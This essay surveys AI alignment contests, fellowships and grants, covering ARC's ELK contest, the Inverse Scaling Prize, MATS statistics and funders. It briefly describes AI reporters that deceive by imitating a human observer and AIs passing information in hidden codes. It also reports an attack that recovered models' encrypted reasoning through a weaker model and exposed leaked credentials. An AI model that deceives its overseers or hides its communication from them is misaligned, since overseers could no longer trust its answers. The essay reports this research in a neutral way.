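ARC treats the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method could produce a reporter that gives false answers. A proposal stands until someone finds a counterexample, and then the builder has to change it or start again.

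In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. If the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer then makes mistakes in training, as the builder wants. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter passes the training but misses an attack based on physics that nobody knows. The builder can then propose AI assistants that teach people the physics, and the breaker can suppose that this takes far more computing power than training the predictor did.

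*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post encouraging people to enter, acknowledges that the contest's scenario is contrived, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why a method that works on real, messy AI systems should fail in such a simple case. They require methods to work even in the worst case because a method that depends on people outsmarting the AI might stop working soon after AI reaches human level, leaving little time to find another.

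### One winning proposal

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), announced $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if it did not solve the problem. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. It could also award prizes for new counterexamples, and entrants could send in a rough outline to find out whether they were on the right track.

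The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round of its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) drew 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC awarded $70,000 in that round, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. He proposed requiring the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions, to be continuous, so that small changes in the world change its answers only slightly.

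Suppose a thief tries ten times to put a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond. Each time the screen goes up twice as fast, and on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator reports the diamond missing every time. A human simulator reports it missing nine times, because a viewer would see the screen going up, and then suddenly reports it present. Training could punish this jump by adding a penalty such as

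penalty = average of |r(z) − r(z′)| over pairs of similar states z and z′

z and z′ are internal states of the predictor, and r is the reporter's answer (1 for "present", 0 for "missing"). If the predictor's states for the ninth and tenth attempts are similar, that pair adds 1 to the human simulator's total and 0 to the direct translator's.

The counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is a predictor whose internal states do not change smoothly with the world. It might store its knowledge as sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "The diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so the two states would count as similar. The direct translator has to change its answer from 1 to 0 between them, while a human simulator can give the same answer for both if the videos look the same. The penalty would therefore favour the human simulator, which is the wrong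 reporter.

Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly may not help, because the world changes abruptly. A slightly different push can send a ball to a completely different place a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator. It still paid Marks, because his idea had survived all the earlier counterexamples and a new one was needed to defeat it.

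### What ARC got for its money

ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them and honourable mentions worth $1,000 each to another 24, for a total of $274,000. No proposal received the $50,000 prize.

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than it had expected. Of the 29 winning entries it lists by type, 16 proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI. The main objection is that the reporter could pass on information in a hidden code, through its choice of words or by making up facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

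ARC admitted that its standards were inconsistent between the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct its mistakes. An expert had to look for a way to break each proposal, so judging many entries took a lot of expert time.

In its later work on ELK, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described formalising the presumption of independence as central to its approach. This is roughly the assumption that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. It is not among the main types of winning proposal, so the contest seems to have added little to the ideas ARC later used, although counterexamples can also help by ruling out approaches before anyone works on them for years.

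### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so such a task may reveal a flaw in how developers train them. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

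The organisers could check the main claim by running the questions on more models, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind. This kept entrants from choosing questions that happened to confuse GPT-3. The organisers also had people answer a sample from each winning task, because a task with wrong answers marked as correct would also show inverse scaling. The people agreed with at least 98% of the marked answers in every task.

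For most tasks, the organisers scored a model by the probability p that it gave to the correct option, after rescaling the probabilities of the offered options so that they added up to 1:

loss = average of −ln p

If a model gives "Y" a probability of 0.3, "N" 0.1 and the rest to other words, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. If "N" is correct, the loss is 1.39, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the other criteria, which included the task's importance, how surprising it was, and whether the trend held across different models.

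The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000: one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. They counted 99 submissions over two rounds. *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the second-round winners, reports over 80 unique submissions, probably because entrants could improve and resubmit their first-round tasks. Eleven submissions won third prizes, totalling $55,000. Entrants had passed the part of the test that a computer could check, but the organisers withheld the rest of the money because no task met their criteria for a larger prize, which also required judgement. Many tasks did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

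### Good bets with bad luck

An anonymous entrant called The Floating Droid won a prize for a task named Hindsight Neglect. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether the person was right to take it. In one, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The average result of this bet is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70 dollars

David wins $5, but taking the bet was still a mistake. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model could learn from these examples either to calculate a bet's expected value or just to check whether the person won money.

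Small models scored at about chance. Larger ones scored below 50%, apparently because they detected the misleading pattern and applied it. McKenzie and colleagues found this worrying because solved examples are a common way to show a model what to do, and no set of examples can cover every situation.

Accuracy on this task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues found similar reversals when they tested PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. With PaLM included, performance fell and then rose again on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and got steadily worse on only four. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four.

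Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn to do an easier task that resembles the real one, while the largest can do the real one. They also point out that a reversal does not mean a model has solved the task. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest.

GPT-4 also failed on Memo Trap, which requires variations on familiar phrases. In one prompt, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model, presumably because it was more likely to write "fonder". On Prompt Injection, where a model should copy a sentence without obeying the command inside it, performance improved with model size at first and then got worse. The contest therefore showed that both improvements and declines seen in small models can reverse in larger ones.

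### What became of the tasks

Newer models reason at length before answering. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning did little harm to performance on the prize tasks. They tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer systems have since replaced. The study varied reasoning length rather than model size, so it doesn't settle whether the original trends persist.

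The researchers had to write new tasks to find ones on which longer reasoning hurts performance. In one, a model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. Ethan Perez, one of the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, also worked on this study, which returned to the contest's central question.

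Other researchers also reused the data. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tested models on the ten multiple-choice tasks at different points in their training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra to explain inverse scaling, even though GPT-4 did well on both in 2023.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports the same phenomenon in ordinary benchmarks. Small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems. On those 115, the small models averaged 66.1% accuracy and the large models 41.5%. The size of this gap means little, because the researchers selected the problems on which small models did better.

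### Which problems suit a contest

| | Alignment Prize, first round | ELK contest | Inverse Scaling Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Over 40 | 197 | 99 |
| Awards | 6 | 56, including honourable mentions | 11 |
| Money paid | $15,000 | $274,000 | $55,000 |
| Money per entry | Under $375 | $1,391 | $556 |

The Inverse Scaling Prize paid much less per entry than the ELK contest and produced something other researchers could use immediately. The main reason is probably that its organisers could test an entry by running it. A good contest problem also has to be small enough to attempt without pay. Both contests gave entrants some feedback along the way, but neither could support research that would take two years to show results.

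The AI Alignment Awards asked for work on how to stop an AI from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and on how to ensure that people can still shut it down. No quick experiment can settle either question, so such a contest depends heavily on its judges. Apart Research, a non-profit, runs hackathons in which teams usually have a weekend to build something and write it up. A weekend is long enough for a small demonstration but rarely for a paper, so Apart also runs a fellowship for promising teams who want to develop their projects further.

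ARC Prize's *Paper Prize*, a contest outside alignment with no connection to the Alignment Research Center, offers $450,000 in 2026 for ideas about how AI can do well on a set of reasoning puzzles. Each paper must come with working code, which is checked automatically but doesn't need a high score. Judges still have to assess the ideas, but they can see whether the method runs. An alignment contest could copy this rule for proposals that are concrete enough to program, though most ELK proposals were not.

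Contests also reward individuals for ideas that may have several sources. One recipient of an early ELK prize estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of his proposal without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He writes in the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he therefore suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money.

### Finding people instead of ideas

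ARC had said from the start that a major purpose of its contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and that it was not looking only for ideas that were new to it. By this standard, the similarity of the proposals matters less, since someone who independently reaches the same point as ARC's researchers may be worth hiring or funding.

Some entrants' comments support this defence. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one person who had been on LessWrong for about a month wrote that an award made them want to try harder. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, another wrote that they had spent a lot of time on approaches that seemed to lead nowhere, but had learned some basics of machine learning.

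The winners' later careers are stronger evidence. Hoagy Cunningham won a prize in 2022, then helped replicate Conjecture's toy experiment and led the paper on sparse autoencoders. Marks later joined Anthropic and advised the project on models trained to keep secrets. But not all the winners were newcomers, since Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky had commented on the ELK report before its publication.

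It is unclear how much difference the contest made even for the newcomers, because people who can write a good proposal in a few weeks might well have entered the field anyway. Measuring the effect would require following the unsuccessful entrants too, or comparing the winners with similar people who never entered. Contests also favour people who can afford to work unpaid, because they pay only the winners, and only after the work is done, whereas a fellowship pays people while they learn.

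The Inverse Scaling Prize selected eleven winning tasks. Its organisers gave the winners $5,000 and made them all co-authors of the paper, including one listed as The Floating Droid.

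## What fellowship records and alumni surveys show

MATS, an independent charity that runs research fellowships, supported many of the experiments on glitch tokens, sparse autoencoders and models that keep secrets. It has had 631 participants since late 2021, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. In winter 2023–24, it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. For summer 2026, its *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows, as MATS now calls its scholars, and 100 mentors.

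### Mentors and money

The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Fellows work full-time on a research project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan the work and get past obstacles. Mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, and non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. One mentor, Neel Nanda, has worked with about 60 scholars.

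For winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and over 80% of applicants get one. The extension matters because ten or twelve weeks is rarely enough to finish a paper. Scholars in the 2024 extension told MATS that they had only started to build momentum by the end of the main programme.

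Money does not seem to have been the main attraction for early participants. In a MATS alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part for no stipend at all. Peers were rated as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one by 82%, and mentorship by 72%. But the survey covered only alumni, so it missed people who couldn't afford to take part.

### From 2,200 applicants to 120 offers

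About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. These figures come from a set of 31 unsigned analyses of selection at MATS, published on a separate website in May 2026. The analyses use application scores and mentors' ratings that only MATS would normally hold, and they recommend changes to its next round of selection, so MATS or someone working for it presumably produced them.

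According to *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to MATS. A language model screened out the weakest and graded the remaining 1,991. Of these, 804 reached the final stage, where mentors reviewed the people who had applied to work with them. Mentors ranked 189 applicants. MATS offered places to 126 of them, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

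On the largest track, for people who run experiments, the grade was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had applied for. An applicant who scored 8 on everything would total 8 with directly relevant experience, but 6.4 with distant experience. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional routes might overlook, but this formula favours people who already do similar work. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who donates to MATS, says in the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that some tangible research output is in practice a requirement.

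The grades were good at identifying applicants whom no mentor would want, but predicting who would do well was much harder. Scores on a programming test predicted who got into three earlier cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. All the application information together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that precise ranking among the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork.

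### Publications by cohort

*C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* combines these applications with a record of what alumni later published.

| Cohort | Fellows | With at least one publication | Share | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 76% | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 10.3 |
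| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 2.2 |

Cohort 5.0 is the main programme of winter 2023–24, and 5.1 is the extension that followed it. The later numbers work the same way, with a new main programme about every six months. Each fellow appears only under the last cohort they joined, so the 42 people under 6.0 did not stay for the extension or return later. Most of those who stayed are under 6.1.

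This makes 6.1 look better and 6.0 look worse than the programme as a whole. Extension fellows had more time and funding, and MATS had selected them twice. Combining the two rows gives a fairer figure of 57 of 75 fellows, or 76%. The combined share is 65% for the fifth round, 77% for the seventh and 59% for the eighth.

The low figure for 9.0 mostly reflects how recent it is. Its fellows had about six months to publish before the analyst counted, compared with about two years for those in 6.0. The data also had no row yet for a 9.1 extension, so anyone continuing their project still counted under 9.0. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from 6.0 to 9.0.

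The same analysis tests whether applications predict who publishes. For each of four cohorts, the analyst fitted a statistical model to features such as education, programming scores and, in later cohorts, reviewers' grades. The models ranked a random published fellow above a random unpublished one 72% to 78% of the time (AUC 0.72–0.78), versus 50% for guessing.

These AUCs are probably too high, because the analyst tested each model on the same people it had been fitted to. The samples are also small. For cohort 7.0, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.94.

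Fellows with stronger applications seem to have been more likely to publish. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the most useful predictor was the reviewers' grade for previous publications. Some of these fellows would presumably have published without MATS, so a high publication rate partly reflects whom the programme admits. The models include only admitted applicants, so they don't measure how many rejected applicants went on to publish.

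### How far a few papers carry the citation count

By its own count, MATS has helped produce more than 220 papers with over 19,000 citations, or about 86 per paper. It also claims an h-index of 59, which means that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each and the rest have at most 59.

These totals show how unevenly the citations must be spread. If there are 220 papers, the 161 outside the top 59 have at most

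161 × 59 = 9,499 citations

The top 59 papers must then have at least 9,501, so 27% of the papers account for at least half of the total. The real distribution is almost certainly more unequal, because this calculation assumes that each of the other 161 papers has the maximum of 59.

Most of the recent growth in citations also seems to come from older papers. An advertisement for the autumn 2026 programme credited MATS with over 200 papers and 12,300 citations. A few months later, the citation count had risen by more than half, but the number of papers had risen by only about a tenth.

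The totals also don't show how much fellows contributed to each paper. MATS features a paper on its website about chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The paper has 19 authors, and MATS identifies one of them, Meg Tong, as a fellow. MATS also says that fellows "helped develop" sparse autoencoders, emergent misalignment and the analysis of glitch tokens. That is fair for all three, but Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders came before the MATS work on them.

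### What alumni reported

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and received 72 responses (a 46% response rate). Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as LessWrong posts (45%). About half of the respondents (49%) were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

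A 46% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. It implies about 157 alumni in total, of whom about 49 said they had published and 85 did not answer. The true share of alumni who had published could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those 85 had, to 85%, if all of them had.

A later MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses, and the analyst warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply. Yet in the four groups from 6.0 to 7.1, 39 of 53 respondents (74%) reported a publication, close to the 113 of 148 (76%) in the publication record, so the bias may be small for this question. However, the record is more recent than the survey, so respondents may have been somewhat ahead of the others when they answered.

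The follow-up to the 2024 extension had the most discouraging results. Five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 scholars. A third were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing a PhD, but three had no paid work. Most had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One respondent had co-founded Decode Research, the organisation that runs Neuronpedia.

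Some alumni in the first survey also described harm. One said the experience made them feel they had no place in the field. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their previous job.

### What would have happened without the programme

None of this shows what MATS caused. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. They also tend to be grateful to a programme that paid for their housing and introduced them to their collaborators, which may bias their answers.

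Self-reports are more convincing when they describe a specific mechanism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other and the programme let them see each other's work before committing to anything. Asking when the founders met could check part of this, but it would still be unclear whether they would have met somewhere else.

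MATS chooses people who are already promising, so comparing fellows with the general public, or even with all applicants, would exaggerate the programme's effect. A lottery among applicants who were about equally good would give the best comparison. The next best is probably to compare fellows with people on the waiting list. In summer 2026, mentors had ranked both the 126 people who received offers and the 63 who did not, and someone could count both groups' publications two years later.

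Applicants who received offers were ranked higher on average, so the comparison should focus on those just above and just below the cut-off. If ranking good applicants is largely guesswork, chance decides many of the places near the cut-off, which makes the two groups more alike and the comparison more reliable.

One cohort would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. Suppose that 70% of those with offers published, and 50% of those on the waiting list. The margin of error on the 20-point difference, using everyone in both groups, would be

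1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 126 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 63) ≈ 0.15

The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 percentage points. Limiting the comparison to people near the cut-off would widen this range. Some people on the waiting list would also get a place later or join another fellowship, which would make MATS look less effective than it is.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, a forum post, is broader but leaves the same question open. Its author collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% of the alumni still seemed to be working in AI safety, a result the author calls preliminary. The profiles probably cover between a third and half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that people who have left AI safety are less likely to list a fellowship that nobody in their new field would recognise. The author also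 reports that several fellowship leaders are keen to know how much difference their programmes make.

### Fellowships run by laboratories

AI laboratories now run their own fellowships for outsiders. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* gives the terms of Anthropic's programme, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes OpenAI's.

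| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, plus an optional 6 to 12 months | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, with housing and meals | $3,850 a week in the US | A monthly stipend |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month for technical projects | About $15,000 a month | Computing support and API credits |
| Mentors | Laboratories, non-profits and government | Anthropic | OpenAI |

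Anthropic says that more than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers or other public technical work. Comparing this with MATS's 76% for its sixth round doesn't show which programme is better, because "public technical work" may include software or a blog post, and Anthropic chooses its fellows from a different group of applicants. OpenAI expects every fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. Its first cohort started on 14 September 2026, so it has no results to compare yet.

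Anthropic and OpenAI give their fellows little special access to their models. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, and OpenAI's cannot use the company's internal systems. For a project that needs only an open model, a laboratory mainly adds money and advice.

The mentored research programme SPAR and LASR Labs, where Szablewski and colleagues did their study of model organisms, are harder to compare with these. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places both one stage earlier, among programmes for people doing their first research project, though it describes the placement as "somewhat vibes based". The LinkedIn data include 13 people who went directly between SPAR and MATS. If SPAR's best people go on to MATS, their papers may be counted in MATS's statistics, so a low publication rate at SPAR would not mean that SPAR had taught them little.

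### Mentors who may also be employers

Critics could object that fellowships make outside research less independent. At MATS, a large group of mentors recruits together, and dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at a session run by Anthropic. Fellows can also propose their own projects. From the second week, the person who pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor and has the final say on important decisions.

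Mentors also influence fellows' job prospects. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who cared more about having worked with a candidate, or a recommendation from someone they trusted, than about publications or interviews. In the 2025 alumni survey, 21 people named a mentor's reference as one of the ways MATS had helped them. A fellow who wants a job at a laboratory therefore has a good reason to stay on good terms with a mentor who works there.

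Nina Panickssery's career shows how this route can work. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored her in 2023. Her paper on steering a Llama model won an award at a major conference, and she then joined Anthropic. Joseph Bloom, who maintained TransformerLens and started SAELens, was a MATS scholar under Nanda and now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

Fellows have published results that laboratories would not welcome. In August 2026, MATS fellows Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer and their co-authors described a way to recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the companies send to users in encrypted form. The researchers passed the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same company, which printed it in full. They decoded 315,320 pieces of reasoning that people had posted publicly and found 182 passwords or other credentials in them.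 They informed the companies before publishing.

The labour market also limits how many independent researchers laboratories can absorb. According to the same interviews, laboratories fill many of the jobs that turn safety research into products with their existing engineers. Only one respondent to the 2024 survey said they worked on making AI more capable. MATS first reported this share as 7%, but corrected it to 1.4% after removing people who were outside the survey's scope or had replied too late.

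Experienced mentors are scarce, and many work at laboratories. Excluding laboratory staff would leave fewer fellowship places and, judging by what alumni valued, worse ones. The greater risk is probably in the choice of questions. Published papers show that fellows can criticise a laboratory, but they don't show which projects fellows avoided or which ones nobody proposed.

MATS has started a residency for up to 30 experienced researchers a year, who can pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months. MATS promises to protect their independence, which a three-month project under a mentor's direction cannot fully do. But it also lists alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" among the people the residency is meant for.

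## Grants, computing costs and access to models

A fellowship pays for living costs and computing for only a few months. Independent researchers without one have to find the money themselves. How much they need depends mainly on whether they study an existing model or train a new one.

### What an experiment costs

To process text, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For their patching test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million activation vectors, one per token, from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Collecting them took about

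2 × 410,000,000 × 7,000,000 ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁵ operations

At 10¹³ operations a second, one processor finishes in about ten minutes. This speed is cautious, because the training hours that the Pythia team reported imply that each of its A100 processors ran about nine times faster, based on about six operations per parameter per token.

The table compares this job with larger ones, assuming a processor rents for $3 an hour. That is close to the price implied by the Pythia team's 2023 estimate of $10 million for repeating its training 25 times. Halving or doubling the price would not change the comparison much.

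| Job | Operations | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting 7 million activations from Pythia-410M | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 10 minutes | $0.50 |
| Collecting 8 billion activations from the same model | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 182 hours | $550 |
| Training both sets of Pythia models, twice | 1.8 × 10²³ | 544,280 hours | $1.6 million |
| Training a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 69 million hours | $210 million |

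Anthropic used 8 billion activations for *Towards Monosemanticity*, but took them from a much smaller model, so collecting them cost less than the figure in the second row. The last row uses the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models, 10²⁶ operations, and assumes newer processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The estimate excludes staff, failed runs and all experiments before the final training run.

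Experiments also fail and need repeating, but running the first job a thousand times would cost only about $500. The researcher's time costs far more. MATS pays a fellow $6,400 a month, enough to rent one processor around the clock for almost three months.

### Small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for independent researchers' time from 2017 until it closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, the grant-making organisation that housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was therefore about $43,000. Individuals could apply at any time without an introduction.

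Independent researchers could not count on more money when a grant ran out. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* gives fictionalised examples of grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent safety research.

Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", people with expertise in AI safety who can each approve grants alone. In 2025, each regrantor started with at least $100,000. Manifund says a grantee can receive the money less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million. The average grant was about $13,600, and the median was about $6,000.

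Many of these grants had little to do with alignment tools. A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI received $100,000. TransformerLens received $18,000 from three regrantors, and SAELens and related projects received $7,000, together just over 1% of the money. Both libraries also had other funders, so the comparison shows only what these regrantors chose to support. A project listed as "thebes' model tinkering" received $21,000, which suggests that an unusual project with no institution behind it could still get funding.

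Some earlier grants led to widely used tools. In July 2023, two regrantors gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 after he had spent six months as an independent researcher. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says that the money paid for six more months, at about $4,200 a month, and that he used it to release SAELens and work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. A separate $2,500 grant was Neuronpedia's first funding.

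Manifund tells these stories to raise money, and it picked them because they turned out well. It also treats later funding as a measure of success, but a later grant shows that another funder was impressed, which is weaker evidence than a useful result. Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Manifund calculates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than it has spent on regranting altogether. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson makes the more modest claim that Manifund's regrantors were Timaeus's first funders, though not its largest.

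Coefficient Giving works on a different scale. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors, gives these figures for 2025. Many are best guesses, and some money may appear in more than one row.

| Funder | Money given | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
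| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund, all programmes | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so a newcomer has to get noticed first. Only part of its $400 million goes to technical research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million from Open Philanthropy for technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder.

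### Why individuals are awkward to pay

The Long-Term Future Fund closed while funding for AI safety was growing quickly. The *Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving to spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing head writes that several fund managers had other work they thought more valuable. He also found that grants to individuals and companies took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds. Over time he had begun to limit which grants he would consider.

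Many private donors in America give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a charity manages for them. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that a researcher who wants money from such an account first needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the grant on their behalf.

Two new funds have taken over most of this work. The Transformative AI Fund, also part of EA Funds, started with about $1 million and typically makes grants of less than $150,000. It accepts applications from individuals at any time. EA Funds argues that whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and that applicants who wait too long for an answer may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. It has promised to publish its response times but has not yet set a target.

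Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and then hold a round about every three months. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $30,000 project, a funder giving away $10 million would pay $20,000 and one giving away $5 million would pay $10,000. The organisers imported most of the Long-Term Future Fund's open applications with the applicants' permission. They plan to announce their first recommendations on 23 October 2026.

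### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched its much larger fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, offering £50,000 to £1 million per project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of applications and about 59% of the shortlist. If all £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000, more than ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

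In *How to apply*, UK AISI welcomes independent teams, but its detailed rules make it hard for them to take part without an institution. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the lead applicant must have an employment contract with a host organisation for the whole grant. This excludes most PhD students from leading a project. The same document says independent researchers can apply and that UK AISI will usually pair them with an organisation to manage the grant. It adds that career changers are less likely to succeed without evidence of earlier work in the field.

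The fund pays the host, which then pays anyone else on the project, so little or nothing could have gone directly to people without an institution. Some may have been paid as consultants on a host's project, which the rules allow. The three projects described in UK AISI's announcement come from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and from academics at Yale, MIT and Stanford. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports four more awards in Canada, each worth up to $165,000 a year. Two went to holders of Canadian research chairs, according to Amii (2026), the institute where they work.

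UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their progress. Someone spending £50,000 evenly over six months would have to cover more than £8,000 before the first payment, which many individuals can't afford, though a university easily can. UK AISI pays in advance only in exceptional cases. The process also takes longer than a regrant, since UK AISI plans for at least eight weeks between the application deadline and a decision.

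In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run more grant programmes for academics. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, its smaller Challenge Fund offered universities and non-profits up to £200,000 per project and also paid in arrears.

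### Access that a grant cannot buy

The Alignment Project can provide cloud computing, dedicated hardware and credits for commercial models' APIs. The credits pay for more queries to a closed model, but even a well-funded outsider cannot inspect its activations unless the developer agrees.

The table sets out what the usual kinds of access allow.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What usually stays closed |
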